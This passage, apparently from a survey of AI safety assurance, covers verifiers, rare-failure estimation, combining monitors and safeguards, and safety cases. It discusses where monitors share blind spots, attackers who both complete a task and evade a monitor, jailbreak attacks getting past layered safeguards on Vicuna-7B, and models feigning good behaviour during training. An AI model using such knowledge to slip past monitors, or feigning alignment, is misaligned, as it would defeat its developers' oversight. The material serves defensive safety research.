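*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies a verifier that faces a similar choice. It learns to check a language model's reasoning one step at a time, and an expert corrects it after each mistake. The correct set of rules is one of |H| candidates. The verifier makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step, and a completeness mistake when it rejects a correct one.

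If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that fit the corrections so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so with a million candidates the verifier makes at most 19 mistakes. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. Each false alarm may then eliminate just one candidate, so with a million candidates the verifier may raise 999,999 false alarms before it finds the correct rules.

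This happens, for example, if exactly one of a million possible steps is wrong and each candidate names a different one. The strict verifier has to reject every step the first time it appears. If it may make a single soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the expert points out the wrong step, and it makes only that one mistake. Balcan and colleagues also prove a limit for any set of candidates. For a million candidates, it gives:

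| Soundness mistakes allowed | Total mistakes needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

These are worst cases, and strict soundness sometimes has no downside. A river-crossing puzzle with 20 moves, each of which may or may not be allowed, has about a million possible sets of rules. A strict verifier can start by rejecting all 20 moves and add each one to its approved list when the expert confirms it, so it raises at most 20 false alarms. Lists of approved actions therefore work well when safe behaviour consists of a limited number of reusable parts, but badly when a few dangerous requests are hidden among millions of harmless ones that have little in common, as with a general chatbot.

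Once a system is in use, even one soundness mistake could be catastrophic. During training, an expert can catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. False alarms matter less if the system can try again. Suppose a model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of getting 20 steps right in a row is 10^−20, but with a perfect verifier it needs only about ten attempts per step. Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for learned verifiers, assuming that the correct rules are among the candidates and that the expert is always right.

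### Can a sound verifier certify complex cases?

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues that every sound verifier has a limit that no amount of computing can overcome. Hasan writes each case (an input, the system's output and the policy it should obey) as a single string x. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This is low for a string of a million zeros and almost certainly high for the results of a million coin tosses.

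By the theorem, a fixed, sound proof system can't prove the statement "x complies with the policy and has a complexity above n" for any x if n is large enough. If it could, a short program could search possible proofs until it found one for such a statement, then print that x. The program would contain only the rules of proof and the number n, so for large n it would be shorter than n bits. The complexity of x would then be below n, which contradicts the statement.

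Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above some level of complexity. This doesn't follow, because the obstacle is proving that a case is complex, which Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a proof system can't do beyond some limit. Proving compliance alone may be easy. If a policy says a car's speed must not exceed 50, the case may include a camera image of any complexity, but the verifier only has to read the speed. Whenever a program can check a policy, running it on a case proves whether the case complies. For some policies no such program exists, for example if the output must be a program that never stops. Any sound verifier for such a policy misses some compliant cases, but this follows from Turing's result about the halting problem.

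Hasan recommends that systems attach a proof to each output. The proof can save the verifier a long search, but it doesn't extend what the verifier can certify, because under the paper's definition a case is already certifiable if a proof of it exists.

### Estimating instead of bounding

If a guaranteed bound is vacuous, one can give up the guarantee and estimate the probability of failure instead. The Alignment Research Center, which works on this approach, gives an example in *Competing with sampling*. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. That is too small to measure by sampling, but a few million runs give a rough estimate of each condition's probability.

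Without assuming independence, one can prove only that the probability is at most one in a million, since the three conditions might always occur together. The estimate is a trillion times lower than this bound only because it assumes independence.

The group's *heuristic arguments* treat quantities as independent unless an explanation of the network's structure shows a connection. This can give the wrong answer, as with the function f(x) = x − x². Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 1/2. Treating the two factors of x² as independent gives x² an average of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and so f an average of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4. The true average of f is 1/6. Adding the variance of x, which is 1/12, to the average of x² corrects the error. Interval arithmetic also ignored the connection between the two terms, but it still gave a valid bound, while the uncorrected estimate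 here is wrong.

The researchers conjecture that a suitable explanation always exists. It may be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people, but an algorithm given the explanation should estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. They expect such an algorithm to do much better than sampling when the network is highly structured.

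So far they have shown this only for simple networks with random weights, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). The method passes an approximate description of the activations from layer to layer without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases it also estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N samples. But training creates connections between neurons that the method doesn't track, and the researchers expect that extending it to trained networks will be much harder.

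Work on trained language models began with very small ones. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared methods for estimating these probabilities when they are between 10^−5 and 10^−9. Methods that search for inputs leading to the token often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's activations as if they were independent tended to overestimate the probability.

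Parulekar and Liu's method approaches the rare event in stages. If nine stages each have a probability of one in ten, given the stage before, the event has a probability of 10^−9, but no stage is hard to sample. When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, this method did better than the older one in two of three models and about equally well in the third. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

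Another way to observe rare outputs is to make the model produce them more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for harmful answers by altering the model's activations, then corrects for the change. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the original is 2,000 times less likely to give those answers, the original's probability is 0.2/2,000, or 10^−4. The method can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. But the estimate omits any kind of harmful answer that the altered model never produces.

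### Forecasting from tests to use

Jones and colleagues forecast how a model will behave over many more queries than anyone has tested. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, even if no sampled answer does. They then extrapolate from the ten queries with the highest probabilities. In their formula, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest probability by a constant. For example, if the highest probability is typically 10^−8 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000, the forecast is 10^−2 for 10,000 queries and 10^−1 for 100,000.

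They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some of the other errors were very large, and the average error corresponds to a factor of about 50. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The forecast also depends heavily on which ten queries happen to rank highest. If one query in a million contains a phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour, the trend among ordinary queries can't be used to predict that behaviour.

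*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often 12 models, including two frontier ones, consume extreme amounts of resources. It also notes that OpenAI's deployment simulations lose resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.

A bound errs in a known direction, and a statistical bound also has a known limit on how often it is wrong. These estimates have neither property, so a low estimate can't certify that a model is safe. They are also hard to check. If a method estimates that a large model fails one time in a billion, confirming even that the rate isn't three times as high would take about a billion tests without a failure. Researchers therefore check their methods on small models or on less rare events. A developer could multiply every forecast by 50 to be cautious, but no theorem guarantees that this is enough for the next model.

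## Combining methods that err in opposite directions

*Bracketing* combines an upper bound from one method with a lower bound from another, so that the true value must lie between them. Interval arithmetic showed that f(x) = x − x² never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 1, and the largest value of f among the three samples was 0.16. The maximum of f therefore lies between 0.16 and 1, and the gap of 0.84 is the remaining uncertainty.

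Work on either side narrows the bracket. Suppose one cuts the input range into four and applies interval arithmetic to each piece:

| Piece | Largest x minus smallest x² | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 − 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.75 − 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 1 − 0.5625 | 0.4375 |

The upper bound falls from 1 to 0.5. Sampling x = 0.5 raises the lower bound to 0.25. These bounds now prove that f never exceeds 0.6 and refute the claim that it never exceeds 0.2, but they don't settle whether it ever exceeds 0.3. With an even number n of pieces, the upper bound is 0.25 + 1/n, so 20 pieces are enough to prove that f never exceeds 0.3. In fact f never exceeds 0.25, but no number of pieces is enough to prove that.

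A bracket doesn't show which of its bounds is inaccurate. Here the lower bound is already exact, so more samples wouldn't improve it, but someone who knew only the two numbers couldn't tell. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, at least one of them is wrong, provided that both concern the same quantity. An attack that succeeds by changing pixels by 8/255 doesn't contradict a proof of robustness to changes of up to 2/255. For the dangerous capabilities of language models, developers have lower bounds from evaluations but no proved upper bounds.

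### Counterexample-guided refinement

Two methods can achieve more if the results of one direct the work of the other. In 2000, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described a way to do this for systems with finitely many states, such as computer chips. Their tool merges the states into groups. One group leads to another if at least one state in it leads to at least one state in the other. The simplified system can therefore do everything the real one can, and possibly more. The tool then works in a loop:

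1. Check the simplified system against the specification. If it contains no violation, the real system is safe.
2. Otherwise, take the counterexample and try to follow it in the real system. If this works, report a real violation.
3. If the path breaks off, the counterexample is spurious. Split the group in which it broke off, and go back to step 1.

For example, a traffic light goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose the tool merges green and yellow into one group called "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" leads to itself, and the simplified light could stay on "go" forever. This breaks the rule that the light must always turn red again, but the counterexample is spurious, and splitting "go" removes it.

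A system with 12 states shows how the tool decides where to split. The groups are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}, and the counterexample passes through all four in order. In the real system, the path can start in 1, 2 or 3 and continue to 4, 5 or 6, but in the third group it reaches only state 9, which doesn't lead to any state in the last group. The counterexample exists only because 9 is grouped with 7, which does lead to the last group but which the real path never reaches. The tool therefore has to separate 7 from 9, and state 8 can go with either. Finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard in general, so Clarke and colleagues use a fast method that may create more groups than necessary.

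Every split makes a group smaller, so the loop must end, at the latest when each group holds a single state. For specifications whose counterexamples are single paths or loops, both of its answers are trustworthy, because "safe" comes from an over-approximation and a reported violation comes from the real system. Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers, which two other tools had failed on. After three refinements, it found a bug that nobody had noticed. For programs with unlimited memory, the loop may never end, as Rice's theorem suggests.

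### May-must analysis

Refinement uses the real system only to test counterexamples found in the simplified one. *May-must analysis* instead builds an over-approximation and an under-approximation side by side. *Compositional May-Must Program Analysis* (Godefroid, Nori and colleagues, 2010) presented SMASH, a tool that stores two kinds of facts about each function in a program. *May* facts set limits on what the function can return, like the statements of Hoare logic. *Must* facts list results that it can return, like those of incorrectness logic. When SMASH checks whether a function can return a certain value, it can use a must fact to confirm that it can or a may fact to rule it out.

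Each kind of fact reduces the work of finding the other. Suppose a program fails if foo(0, j) returns 1. If j is above 0, foo returns bar(0) + 1, where bar is a long and complicated function. Otherwise foo returns 1. A bug finder might search the many paths through bar for one that returns 0. If a may fact already shows that bar(0) is never 0, SMASH skips that branch and immediately finds that the program fails for any j of 0 or less.

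Must facts can shorten a proof in the same way. Suppose another function takes one branch if bar returns more than 10 and a different branch otherwise, and SMASH has to prove that neither branch gives a negative result. It could spend a long time trying to show that one of the branches is never taken. If must facts show that bar can return values above 20 and values below 5, both branches are reachable, and SMASH can start bounding their results immediately.

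Godefroid and colleagues tested SMASH on 69 Windows Vista device drivers, with 2,301 checks in all. An earlier tool, which also combined the two analyses but didn't store facts about functions for reuse, took 117 hours and ran out of time on 61 checks. SMASH took 44 hours and ran out of time on nine. Both tools found 64 bugs, so SMASH's 52 additional answers were all proofs.

A test on 16 of the drivers separates the benefit of combining both kinds of fact from the benefit of storing facts at all, which that comparison doesn't do. The total time was about 41.5 hours when the tool stored only may facts, 29 hours with only must facts, and 8 hours with both. On average, about a third of the facts used in a proof were must facts, and about a third of those used to find a bug were may facts. *Alternation for Termination* (Harris, Lal and colleagues, 2010) uses a similar alternation to decide whether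 programs always stop, refining an over-approximation and an under-approximation of each loop in turn.

### Attacks inside a verifier

Neural network verifiers that use branch and bound work much like refinement. Before splitting a region further, they check whether the relaxation's counterexample is spurious. But many tools work through the resulting pieces in the order they created them. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, a verifier that starts with the pieces most likely to contain a real counterexample.

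Oliva ranks the pieces by how many cuts led to each one and by how far its bound falls short of a proof. More cuts leave less over-approximation, so an apparent violation is more likely to be real. The over-approximation thus guides the search for counterexamples even where it proves nothing. Because the ranking can mislead, a variant of Oliva sometimes picks less promising pieces early in the search.

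On 690 problems with small image classifiers, Oliva was up to 80 times as fast as existing verifiers. The speedup was largest for properties that turned out to be false, because one real counterexample ends the search. If a property is true, the tool has to prove every piece safe, so the order in which it checks them makes little difference.

### Detectors in parallel

Learned detectors offer no such proofs, and combining them only trades one kind of error for the other. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and raise a false alarm on 2% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. The last two columns apply the rates to the earlier example of 10 million conversations, 100 of them harmful:

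| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Harmful cases caught | Number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 2% | 90 | 200,000 |
| Alarm if either monitor raises one | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% | 1 − 0.98² = 3.96% | 99 | 396,000 |
| Alarm only if both do | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | 0.02² = 0.04% | 81 | 4,000 |

Flagging a case only when both monitors raise an alarm suits a setup where a monitor that uses little compute passes suspicious cases to one that uses more, but the pair then misses any case that either monitor misses. Flagging a case when either monitor raises an alarm suits situations where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Researchers also use this second rule when they keep every circuit component that noising or denoising finds.

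Combining two sound verifiers avoids this trade-off. A pass from either is a proof, so a developer can ignore any warning that only one of them raises, which removes false alarms without adding misses. Likewise, a counterexample from either of two attacks is real, so running both finds more violations without adding false alarms.

The 1% in the table depends on the two monitors missing different cases. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful cases, both miss the same case with probability

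p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and, for two monitors with the same miss rate, 1 if they always miss the same cases. With two miss rates of 10%, the formula gives 1% + 9% × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%, so that the second monitor adds nothing.

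A shared blind spot limits how much combining monitors can help, even if all their other errors are independent. Suppose 8% of harmful conversations are in a language that neither of two monitors was trained on, and both miss all of these. Each misses another 2% by chance. Together they still miss 8.04% of harmful conversations, and adding eight more monitors of the same kind would only reduce this to about 8%.

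*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the same point about methods for training safe AI. If ten methods each have a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster requires all of them to fail, the chance of disaster is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent and one in ten if they always coincide.

### How correlated are the errors?

Language models make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. These are errors in predicted probabilities, not missed dangers, so the 0.77 shouldn't be used in the formula above. But it suggests that asking a second model adds less than asking a second person.

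Better models don't seem to solve the problem of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more of them among models that were individually accurate, and among models with the same developer or base architecture. A company that uses one of its models to monitor another should therefore expect both to make some of the same errors.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured the overlap for safeguards directly. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small language model with weak safety training, and ran automated attacks with 100 harmful requests. One safeguard was a large classifier called the guard model. For any two of the other six, separate attacks succeeded on much the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Most of this overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others,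 rather than because the safeguards share weaknesses. Two runs of the attack on the model with no safeguards agreed just as closely, with a correlation of 0.62.

The overlap harms anyone relying on the safeguards, whatever its cause. But the cause affects the remedy, because replacing a safeguard with one of a different design may not help if the same requests get past both.

All seven safeguards received the same 800 attack prompts, and four let almost all of them through. Two of those four blocked nothing, so their failures coincided perfectly. A high correlation here reflects safeguards that blocked little or nothing, and is little evidence of how similar their designs are.

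Testing the safeguards separately also made the combined system look better than it was. Without the guard model, the combined system failed on 10 percentage points more requests than the separate results predicted. The full set of safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, while the separate results predicted 60%. The guard model by itself cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time. Most of the results come from one weak target, so the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models. Still, developers can't safely estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards, so they have to attack the assembled system to measure it.

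The evidence on training methods so far rests on judgement. Dung and Mai assessed seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the methods train a model on ratings from people, on ratings from another AI, or on supervision by a weaker system. These three fit easily into current practice, but they could all fail under the same five conditions. In one, the model learns early on to feign good behaviour. In another, judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.

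By contrast, Dung and Mai find only one clear weakness shared by debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activations. Either could fail if the model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously. This limited overlap makes the pair attractive to combine, but nobody has shown that the two work together in a frontier model, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory.

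### Arguments in series

Many safety arguments multiply figures from different methods, but the product of a lower bound and an upper bound is not a bound in either direction. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts at a dangerous task in an evaluation, and a monitor misses at most 5% of successful attempts. The 2% is a lower bound on what the model could do with better prompts and tools, while the 5% is an upper bound on what the monitor misses. Their product is 0.1%, but the true share of attempts that succeed unnoticed could be higher or lower. If the true success rate is 40% and the monitor misses 5%, the share is 2%, or 20 times as high. If the success rate is 2% and the monitor misses only 1%, the share is 0.02%.

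For an upper bound on the result, every step must err towards making it too high, so both factors here must be upper bounds. If nobody can bound the success rate, the only safe assumption is 100%. The evidence then supports an upper bound of 5%, which is 50 times the tempting answer of 0.1%.

The two figures must also refer to the same cases. A monitor that misses 5% of all attempts may miss a much larger share of the successful ones, because a skilled attacker may be good at both doing the task and evading the monitor. Multiplying the success rate by 5% would then be wrong even if both figures were upper bounds.

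If an argument subtracts one figure from another, the two must err in opposite directions. Suppose the yearly risk of some harm is between 2 and 4 units without an AI assistant and between 3 and 5 with it. The assistant then adds at most 5 − 2 = 3 units. An analyst who used the high figure for both, intending to be cautious, would get 5 − 4 = 1 and understate how much risk the assistant could add.

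### A published safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant whose capabilities would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past the safeguards, and records how long they need. A mathematical model then uses these times to estimate how much the assistant would increase the risk from amateurs attempting a large-scale attack.

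The case explicitly requires its main links to be conservative. For the added risk to be an upper bound, the estimates must err as follows:

| Estimate | Must err towards | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | too short | red team |
| Time lost when accounts are banned | too short | another red team and experts |
| Help the assistant would give without safeguards | too much | capability evaluations and experts |
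| Chance of success without any assistant | too low | experts |
| Number of attempts, and damage from each success | too high | experts |

Red teams and capability evaluations tend to understate risk. A red team may miss a faster way past the safeguards, so it can overestimate how long an attack takes, and evaluators may underestimate how much the model would help an attacker. Clymer and colleagues compensate for the red team's errors by hiring people who are more skilled than the amateurs they represent and paying them well for success. They rely on experts to adjust the capability results far enough upwards.

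One of the claims doesn't meet the rule as written, because it requires the test requests to be "representative" of those that real attackers would make. A representative sample can make the safeguards look either better or worse than they are. Clymer and colleagues later suggest a stronger version, which uses requests chosen to be especially easy to get answered. If the red team fails on those, attackers will probably fail on harder ones.

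For some quantities, neither a high nor a low estimate is always cautious. One example is how long attackers are willing to work, which the model also needs as an input. If attackers give up after a day, the assistant may not help them enough to matter, while many who would persist for years might succeed without it. The assistant could add the most risk for attackers between these extremes, so a developer would have to try a range of values and use the worst result.

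### Margins and stated confidence

Applying this rule strictly would exclude much of the available evidence. Real safety cases combine proofs, tests, expert opinion and experience from similar systems, and few of these provide an upper bound. Replacing each with its worst possible value would usually make the conclusion vacuous. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their model's inputs are highly uncertain, and warn that overly conservative evaluations could result in "crying wolf" and burden companies for no reason.

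A developer can answer this objection by adding a margin to each uncertain figure and stating how confident it is that the margin is large enough. Suppose the developer multiplies the measured success rate of 2% by ten. It is 95% confident that the true rate is below 20%, and 95% confident that the monitor misses at most 5% of successful attempts. The upper bound is then 20% × 5% = 1%. Each figure has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that either is wrong is at most 10%, and the developer can be at least 90% confident in the 1% bound.

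The margin also has to be based on evidence. In the CyberSecEval 2 example, better tools raised a model's success rate from 5% to 100%, so a tenfold margin would have been too small.

A margin can also be a period of time. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody published a method that defeated all the safeguards. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level. A developer who always responds within one month would have two months to spare. But the developer would have no such margin against attacks that take only a few days to carry out.

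In *Confidence* (2007), Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright argue that anyone making a claim about a system's dependability should quantify their confidence in it. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues add that such claims are rarely certain and that expert judgement will probably always play a part.

Stating the confidence can reveal how weak a claim is. If a developer is 90% confident that at most 1% of attempts succeed unnoticed, the worst case consistent with this is that all of them do in the remaining 10%. The overall probability could then be as high as

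0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

Lowering the 1% bound to zero would reduce this figure only to 10%, while raising confidence in the assumptions to 99% would reduce it to about 2%. Past a certain point, a developer gains more from checking its assumptions than from tightening its bound.

High confidence is hard to reach when an argument has many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines one claim from a safety case about cyberattacks, that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on seven smaller judgements, all of which must be right. If each judgement had 95% confidence, multiplying them would give only 70% confidence in the claim. To reach 95% for the claim, each judgement needs about 99.3%.

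Multiplication assumes that the doubts are independent. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower bound on confidence that holds however they are related, here 100% − 7 × 5% = 65%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the sum doesn't need it. With their illustrative figures for the cyberattack case, multiplication gave a confidence of about 20%, while the doubts summed to more than 100%, so the lower bound was zero and therefore uninformative.

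These numbers depend on judgements that may differ between experts, so they can't replace a check of the argument itself. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assess confidence by estimating probabilities, checking the logic, having challengers look for flaws in the case, and examining the risks that remain. Barrett and colleagues recommend including challengers from outside the company. As with attacks on a neural network, finding no flaw doesn't prove the argument sound.

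Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting a claim with several different arguments might make it easier to reach high confidence. Two independent arguments that each have a 10% chance of being wrong would both be wrong only 1% of the time. But if both rely on the same capability evaluation, a single elicitation failure could invalidate both, and the chance that both are wrong could be as high as 10%.
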